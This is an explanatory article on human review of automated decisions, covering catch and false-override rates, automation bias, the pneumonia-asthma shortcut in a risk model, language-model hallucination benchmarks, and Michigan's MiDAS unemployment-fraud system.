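# Human review of automated decisions by AI systems

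## What a review point is and how its effect is measured

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what a computer system has decided, or proposes to decide, and can change it. Welfare agencies, banks, hospitals, courts and software companies use some version of it, mainly because automated systems make mistakes that their builders did not foresee and a person who looks at the case may notice them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and stepping in. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. An organisation can therefore hire reviewers, train them and log their work without making its oversight effective.

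The system under review need not use AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. It also advises organisations to treat a system that only recommends as if it decided, wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The effect of review is calculated the same way in all these cases.

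### Where a person can stand

An agency that uses software to decide benefit claims can have people review the decisions at different points. A caseworker may have to approve every decision before the letter goes out. The software may instead settle most claims alone and hold some for a caseworker, such as those with conflicting documents. The agency may also let every decision go out and have someone check a few hundred at the end of the month, or have a person review a decision only when the claimant appeals. Many agencies combine several of these approaches.

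*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the shorthand that engineers and lawyers use for some of these positions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and looks at aggregate performance. The month-end check is an example of review "over the loop". The scheme does not cover appeals, although an appeal is the only contact many claimants have with a human being.

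These arrangements differ in timing. A claimant whose benefit the software wrongly stops will miss the rent unless somebody sees the case before the decision takes effect. A review point is a stage at which a person examines an automated decision and can change it at that moment. Only approval of every case and advance review of selected cases qualify. Advance review of selected cases protects only the cases that reach a person, so its effectiveness depends heavily on routing, the rule that picks them.

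Reviewing a sample of decisions at the end of the month comes too late to protect the people in it, and EDPS points out that errors outside the sample may never be found. The review can still protect next month's claimants if the agency finds a pattern of errors and fixes the software. An appeal can restore a claimant's money, but only if the claimant knows something went wrong and has the time and courage to challenge it.

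### What to count

Once a review point is in the right place, its effect depends on what the reviewer does with the cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, says that an organisation should record whether the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Lonkar wants these outcomes counted because the existence of a checkpoint is not evidence of safety.

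The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers correct. The false override rate is the share of its correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. The override rate is the share of all decisions that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. Any case-management system can log overrides, and ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to do so and to record the reasons. The catch rate and the false override rate are harder to measure because they require knowing which decisions were correct.

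These two rates tend to rise and fall together. A reviewer works from imperfect evidence and has to decide how suspicious a case must look before changing it. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more good decisions. Psychologists study such choices with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person flags a case. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Telling reviewers to "be more critical" may therefore only make them readier to flag cases. To make them better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, an organisation probably has to provide something extra, such as more time or information that the system lacked.

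Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that produced both. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts to rely on.

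The size of the bias varies a good deal. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measure of tumour cells lay above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, which appear to have a modest influence on them at most. An organisation therefore has to measure its own reviewers' bias rather than take a figure from the literature.

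### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000. They catch 60% of the errors, which is 120, and miss the other 80. They also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors. After review, 178 decisions are wrong, 22 fewer than before.

These reviewers changed 218 decisions, so their override rate is 2.18%. A second team could review the same decisions and also change 218, but correct only 40 errors and make 178 correct decisions wrong. That would leave 160 of the original errors and add 178, for a total of 338. Both teams would have the same override rate, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

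A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. The officers could have checked the recommendations carefully and found them nearly always right, or they could have hardly checked them at all.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines nearly 38,000 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

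It is difficult to tell whether those overrides were good decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the economists could use the defendants released by the most lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely more lenient would not look less skilled.

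By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using information well that wasn't available to it. Both groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

### When review reduces errors

The worked example turns into a general condition. Write e for the system's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. For each decision, review removes c × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

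**c × e > f × (1 − e)**

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.0098, so review narrowly passes. If the supplier then cuts the system's error rate to 1% and the reviewers work exactly as before, they correct 60 of 100 errors but spoil 99 of 9,900 correct decisions. Review then raises the total number of errors from 100 to 139. It breaks even at an error rate of f / (c + f), which here is about 1.6%.

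| 10,000 decisions | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team, 2% error rate | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 | 2.18% |
| Second team, 2% error rate | 200 | 40 | 178 | 338 | 2.18% |
| First team, 1% error rate | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 | 1.59% |

Actual reviewers may do much worse than 60% and 1%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted among the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement had led to a change, review would have reduced errors only for a system that was wrong more than 18% of the time.

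In In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux imagine a hospital tool, "DocBot", that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. They ask how often the doctors will be able to tell DocBot's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose the question is yes or no, the doctors are equally accurate whether DocBot is right or wrong, and they always impose their own view. Out of 1,000 patients, they correct 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but overturn 180 of its 900 correct answers, which doubles the errors to 200. To do better than DocBot, they would have to override it only when they had unusually good grounds.

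People do not seem to hold back in this way. *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that a decision aid was 80%, 90% or 100% reliable and told others nothing. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. In every other group, people using the aid made less accurate decisions than the aid would have made alone.

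The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks where an operator watches an automatic controller and takes over when it fails. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens, and the skills needed for a takeover fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment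 in operator training.

Rarity also affects the numbers in the formula. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people paid to sort items miss a larger share of their targets as the targets become rarer. In one of its studies, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. False alarms also became less common. So when a system improves and its errors become rarer, its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate may both drop, and the assumption above that they stay at 60% and 1% is a simplification. It isn't obvious in advance which drop will matter more, so figures from the old system aren't enough to tell whether review of the new one still helps.

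### Severity and cost

Some errors matter much more than others, although they have all counted the same so far. Lonkar gives the example of software that misreads a letter in a paragraph of prose and software that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Each has made one error, but the second is clearly worse. A serious error is a wrong decision that does grave or hard-to-reverse harm to the person affected, and a few of these can outweigh hundreds of minor ones.

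Let H be the average harm that reviewers prevent when they catch an error, h the average harm of a false override, and k the cost of reviewing one decision, all in the same unit. Review is worth having if

**c × e × H > f × (1 − e) × h + k**

In the simplest case, reviewers catch every error and spoil nothing, and the condition simplifies to e > k / H. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests AI reviewers in such a case. A full check takes 27 minutes and an error that escapes wastes 600 minutes, so checking saves time once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The AI reviewers mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched near that error rate. Human reviewers might behave differently.

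In the system with a 1% error rate, review raised the number of errors from 100 to 139, but it can still reduce total harm if some errors are much worse than others. For example, five of the 100 original errors might be serious, each doing 100 times the harm of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, reviewers who catch 60% of both kinds prevent 57 units of ordinary harm and 300 units of serious harm. Their 99 false overrides, if all are ordinary errors, add 99 units of harm, so review prevents a net 258 units. If an ordinary error costs $200, that reduction is worth $51,600, or $5.16 per decision, which would pay for about ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

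The result is fragile, though. If three of the 99 false overrides are serious, false overrides cause 396 units of harm, more than the 357 that review prevents, and the agency would do better without reviewers. The gain also depends on whether reviewers catch serious errors as often as trivial ones. If they catch only one of the five serious errors, the gain falls to 58 units, or $1.16 per decision, which pays for little more than two minutes of review.

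Those are the quantities an organisation is least likely to know. If serious errors occur five times in 10,000 decisions, a random check of 300 decisions will miss all of them about 86% of the time. Lonkar shows formally that, in general, the real error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. This is partly why some organisations slip known mistakes into their reviewers' daily work, as airports do with baggage screeners.

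Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect regulators to choose somewhere between checklists and experiments that test whether reviewers detect and correct errors. Checklists are easier to use. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that reviewers have been trained, that they know about automation bias and that there is a stop button, but all of this can be true even if the reviewers catch no errors.

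## Why AI conclusions can look illogical: a pneumonia risk model

Bainbridge's plant operator cannot verify the computer's decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Many reviewers are in the same position, and how well they do depends on whether wrong decisions look wrong. In a hospital research project in the mid-1990s, a program trained on patient records concluded that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This looked wrong to doctors, but the program had not miscalculated, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

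### From the records to the rule

The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) describes home treatment as antibiotics and advice to call if the patient did not feel better. This is cheaper for patients who really are at low risk, and safer because hospitals are dangerous places for people with weak immune systems, but it could be fatal for a patient whom the program wrongly rates as low risk.

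The programs learned from the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records therefore linked asthma to a lower death rate, and one program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)".

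The rule correctly described what had happened in those hospitals, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets a bed. In an invented example, 1,000 asthma patients catch pneumonia, and 5% of them die if they get intensive care but 20% die if they stay at home. If they all get intensive care, the records show 50 deaths. That 5% death rate is lower than the rate of about 11% for all pneumonia patients, so the program rates asthma patients as low risk. If a hospital sends the same 1,000 patients home because of that rating, 200 die.

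The program estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), the probability that an asthma patient dies when given the care such patients usually got. The hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home), the probability that an asthma patient dies if sent home. If doctors sent nearly every asthma patient to intensive care, the records contain almost no information about this second probability, and more records of the same kind would not help.

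Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either. Developers usually hold back some patients' records and check the program's predictions on them. But the held-back asthma patients had also received intensive care, so rating them as low risk improved a program's score. The project's most accurate programs, neural networks, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. In the 2017 talk, Caruana imagines a program trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and still calls it unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

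### Why a neural network would have hidden the rule

The asthma rule never guided admissions, because the researchers saw it before the clinical trial they were planning. They saw it only because one of the less accurate methods happened to produce rules that a person could read. A neural network calculates its output from many weights acting together, so a doctor who looked through them would find no rule about asthma to object to.

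The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern because they were trained on the same kind of data. They could have fixed this by retraining the networks without asthma patients, deleting the asthma column, or relabelling the asthma patients as deaths, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned to send them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which gives each factor one weight and adds the weights up. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

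Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to get the accuracy without the secrecy. They used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, and a type of model that has the form

**g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)**

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed function that converts it to a risk score, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts and can be drawn as a coloured map. Because the model only adds these pieces, a doctor can inspect them one at a time. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a much less readable method called random forests (0.846).

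The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could flatten or redraw. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing anything. Deleting the asthma graph might still leave some of the asthma pattern in the model, because wheezing is another of the 46 facts.

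The people who found the rule were examining the whole model before anyone used it, whereas a reviewer sees one patient and one risk score. A doctor might well object to a low score for an asthma patient, since doctors know that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. If the pattern contradicted nothing the doctor knew, the low scores it produced would look like any others. Listing the factors behind each score might help, though experiments are needed to show whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions.

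### Five causes of odd conclusions

The asthma rule is an example of **shortcut learning**, in which a model relies on a misleading correlation that holds in its training data but not where people use the model. The pneumonia records contain another such correlation that seems much more harmless. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured had a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors seldom order this test for people who seem healthy. The missing test reflected the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would predict a lower risk for all its patients.

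Predicting a stand-in for the real goal causes problems even when the correlations are sound. The hospitals wanted to know who would benefit from admission, but the programs predicted who would die. Deaths are easy to find in a record, while measuring the benefit of admission requires knowing what would have happened to the patient at home. Relabelling the asthma patients as deaths would have made the programs rate them as higher risk, but, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it would also have confused receiving care with dying.

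Some conclusions look strange because of **missing context**. The 46 facts covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, but not later treatment, so the model could not connect the survival of asthma patients with intensive care. Fraud software that has only a claimant's averaged wages also lacks context. Sometimes the person who asks the question leaves something out. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 problems in theoretical physics and later discovered that two did not fully specify which conventions to use. An answer could look wrong only because it followed a different convention from the examiner's, so the grading had to allow for that.

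**Inputs unlike the training data** are a fourth cause. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so the records contained no heart rate between 40 and 120. If a clinic entered a healthy rate of 72, it would be relying on a part of the model's risk curve that is a guess.

Language models, which learn from and produce text, can also **invent facts**, errors usually known as hallucinations. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test for these errors for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model may answer a question or decline. If a wrong answer scored the same as no answer, guessing could only raise a model's score, so the test's net score penalises wrong answers but not declining.

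The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. A rate of 50% does not mean half of the model's answers are false.

The rates differ widely. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The table below adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated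 from the published scores.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

Which of these models is best depends on what happens after it answers. Fable 5.2 gets far more questions right than Argon, but a reviewer has to find its 12 wrong answers among 79 right ones. Argon openly leaves half the questions unresolved, so an organisation can pass those to a person.

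A reviewer's experience with one model may also be a poor guide to its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm then replaced many of the questions, so those figures are not exactly comparable with later ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI's rate later rose from 50% to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and both of those figures come from the new questions. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

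### The dispute over understanding

People often explain odd conclusions by saying that the machine lacks understanding. This seems clearly right for the pneumonia programs, because asthma was only a column in their data table and they had no information about what asthma is or what happens in an intensive care unit. Researchers disagree about whether language models also lack understanding.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and picks up the patterns in the islanders' messages until it can impersonate one of them. A bear then attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a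 useful answer.

*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues, provides evidence for the other side. The researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could still work out the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered position. Training on sequences alone can therefore produce an internal model of what the sequences describe, at least in a world as small and tidy as Othello.

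Models now do things that would have surprised both sides in 2020. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use tools such as a web browser, have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 less famous physics problems from specialists. The problems are new and unpublished, and each would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without hints, at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

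Sceptics can also find support in the same paper. The agents scored about as well without web access as with it, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialised papers, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Most of the problems extend a known result using known techniques. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few solutions may have leaked. Chandra and colleagues also report that agents have poor taste in new research problems and rarely swap a problem that proves too hard for an easier, equally interesting one, though they present this as their own experience rather than a measurement.

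Still, memory alone can't explain correct answers to calculations that nobody had published, let alone proofs of open problems. The view that these models only repeat patterns from their training text now looks untenable. Whether they understand anything in a fuller sense depends on what "understand" means. A physics score gives no reason to change your mind if you think understanding requires a body or conscious experience.

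An organisation designing a review stage, such as a benefits office, can leave this dispute open because it only needs to know when the system fails. Some of that is testable. For instance, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options, or turns the question into its negative.

### Whether errors fall where people expect them

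People presume that a colleague who can do a hard calculation can also do an easy one, and that a colleague who is very good at physics will say so when they don't know a date. Reviewers who expect the same of machines will look for errors in the wrong places. GPT-6 Astra failed on one physics problem out of 50, but on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know.

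The physics test produced other, similar surprises. An open-weight model called GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. The extra information did not cause the whole difference, and with only one run per agent, chance could have had a large effect. Most of the gap came from a set of linked problems, in which GLM made a sign error near the start and carried it through the rest. A reviewer who judged those answers one by one might have mistaken a single error for several unrelated ones. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra dismissed as impossible two problems that it solved when it could search.

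If errors fell where people expect them, reviewers could concentrate on the decisions that look illogical and let the others through. The condition from the worked example shows how much this would demand. Suppose reviewers overrule every decision that looks illogical and no others, and that overruling a wrong decision always puts it right. The catch rate c is then the share of wrong decisions that look illogical, and the false override rate f is the share of right decisions that do. Review reduces the number of errors only if

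**c / f > (1 − e) / e**

If a system is wrong 20% of the time, overturning decisions that look illogical does more good than harm only if wrong decisions look illogical more than four times as often as right ones. That seems achievable. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, wrong decisions have to look illogical more than 49 times as often. If even 2% of its correct decisions look illogical to reviewers, 98% of its errors would have to look illogical to break even.

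The errors of better systems are probably also harder to see. Chandra and colleagues report that some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, GLM and Gemini 3.8 Flash took formulas for a five-dimensional space from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes. In one problem it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified. In another it misstated how fast an infinite series approaches its limit. With so few errors, the pattern could be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if the easy mistakes disappear first.

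Simple models also produce plausible errors. In the pneumonia records, patients without a blood urea nitrogen result had a lower risk. That pattern looks sensible, but it would mislead a hospital that changed its testing habits. The heart-rate curve looks bizarre but does no harm as long as staff keep entering normal rates as zero. Invented facts may be the hardest errors to spot, since a false date or dosage can look just like a true one.

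Correct answers can also look wrong. When Chandra and colleagues first graded GPT-6 Astra, they thought it had made errors in several more problems. They went back to the specialists who had written those problems and found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched Astra's.

If the physicists had been reviewers with the power to replace Astra's answers with their own, they would have corrected the one real error but spoiled several correct answers. If they had spoiled three, the number of wrong answers would have risen from one to three. These graders were comparing each answer with an expert's worked solution, which is much stronger evidence than a feeling that something looks odd. Even so, the comparison could have missed mistakes that Astra and the specialist both made, because nobody had a reason to recheck answers on which they agreed.

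An odd conclusion is still a good reason to investigate. The pneumonia researchers asked why asthma patients had done so well and found the answer in how hospitals treated them, which the programs had no record of. The physicists asked the specialists to check their solutions again. In both projects, the people who noticed the odd result looked for more evidence before deciding who was wrong. Few review stages allow much time for this. A specialist could take a day to check one of the physics answers by solving the problem independently, and the agent had produced that answer for a little over two dollars.

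## Benefit fraud in Michigan and a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania

Reviewers need something to check an automated decision against, and agencies differ greatly in what they provide. In Michigan's unemployment agency, staff who handled suspected fraud mostly had the software's own wage figures and applied its rules. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff saw a computer's risk score but also knew what the caller had reported and could open the family's records. Both systems gave wrong outputs in real cases, so it is possible to see how staff responded to them.

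### How the Michigan software found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued findings of unemployment fraud without prior human approval. It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency supplied, and did not learn from data. In a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described how it worked.

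The process began when an employer's wage report did not match what a claimant had told the agency. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often by posting it to an online account. The rules treated claimants as having committed fraud if they did not answer within 10 days (14 on paper). They also treated certain answers as fraud, even if the claimant stated that they had not given false information on purpose. The program could not establish whether a claimant had meant to deceive. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS moved to seize tax refunds, and the agency could take money from wages.

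Many of the mismatches came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a claimant's right to benefits depends on what they earned in a particular week. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an earlier opinion from the same court that summarises the claimants' complaint, describes an "income-spreading" formula that divided the quarter's total evenly among its weeks, even if a claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them.

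Suppose a claimant earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and earns nothing in the next eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week. Averaging assigns $4,000 of income to the eight weeks of unemployment, so a claimant who honestly reported no earnings seems to have lied eight times. The quarterly total is still right because averaging also removes $4,000 from the five working weeks, but the claimant wasn't asking for benefits in those weeks.

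One of the people who sued received a notice that listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $362 for each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Averaging produces identical weekly figures like these. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, but the figures did not show which weeks she worked.

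MiDAS also lacked access to documents that the agency already had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes a man who faxed in his form. The agency scanned it into a filing system that MiDAS could not read, and he was then found to have committed fraud. A judge reversed the finding in January 2015.

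### What the state found when it looked again

The agency later re-examined the old findings in stages, starting with cases that the computer had settled alone. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases by the end of 2016 and found no fraud in 93% of them. It then turned to cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also worked on. In May, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far. The agency published the final totals in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

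| Announced | Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Later accounts often apply the 93% figure too widely. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, gives it as the error rate for more than 60,000 findings. Michigan Public (2017) reported a rate of 70%, or about 44,000 reversals, for all the cases in the final review. The first batch seems to have had a higher error rate than the rest. If it is part of the 40,195 computer-only cases in the final review, the agency reversed only about 74% of the others.

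The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It dropped findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. The percentages therefore measure the share of findings the agency could not support, which is probably higher than the share of people who owed nothing. A fraud finding still mattered for people who had been overpaid, because the fourfold penalty turned a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 debt.

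The drop from 85% to 44% may have causes other than human review, because the agency did not choose at random which cases went to staff. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as also including contact with the claimant, and people who answer an agency's letters may differ from people who never receive them. Staff may also have received the cases with better evidence.

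The categories were also loose. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and "more than 20,000" without. By August it counted 22,589 with and 40,195 without, so it had probably reclassified some cases.

The totals also include only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared. If staff received 100 accusations, 85 of them wrong, they would have to clear about 73 of the 85 and none of the other 15 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% by clearing people alone. That is a catch rate of 86%. But the share could also be 44% if they received stronger cases and cleared nobody. It is therefore impossible to tell from the reversal rates whether reviewers caught most of the wrong accusations or none of them.

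### What the staff did

According to the court records, staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. An unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud whether staff or MiDAS handled the file. In several files, an employee opened the case and the computer then changed its status from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, sometimes late at night.

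In one case file, employees' names appeared beside almost every step. The agency had mailed a questionnaire to an address in Flint that the claimant said she had left, although she didn't clearly remember when. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She then phoned about something else and gave her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal two years later. The people who worked on her case had good reason to suspect that she had never seen the questions, but under the rules her failure to reply was enough for a finding of fraud.

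The agency's reasons for reversing staff cases show the same weakness. By May 2017, 72% of those reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. Nearly 95% of the reversals depended on facts the agency lacked when it first decided.

An investigator could have spent hours on the $6,500 file without finding the mistake, because it would contain only a quarterly total, a weekly average and the claimant's denial. Dividing $6,500 by 13 weeks again would still give $500. Only the claimant, a payslip or the employer's weekly records could show when the work had stopped. Reviewers who see the same faulty data as the system and follow the same rules will usually repeat its error, however careful they are.

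This is especially frustrating because even random review would have reduced the number of errors. If 85% of findings are wrong, staff who tossed a coin to decide whether to overturn each one would, on average, correct 425 out of 1,000 findings and wrongly overturn 75, while staff who apply the system's rules to the system's data correct none.

The administrative law judges who heard appeals had much more information, since claimants could bring their own documents and tell their side. The agency acknowledged that hearings often revealed facts it had lacked. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they reviewed. But only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7%, led to an appeal. Many claimants learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal, some when their tax refund was taken.

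Employees eventually warned the agency's director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she then switched off automatic findings, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The problem was easier to see across thousands of unanswered questionnaires than in a single one. The following month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and a chance for the accused to reply.

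Staff now make all fraud findings and contact the claimant or employer when they need more information. Michigan law forbids findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that in 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. In the federal case, an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

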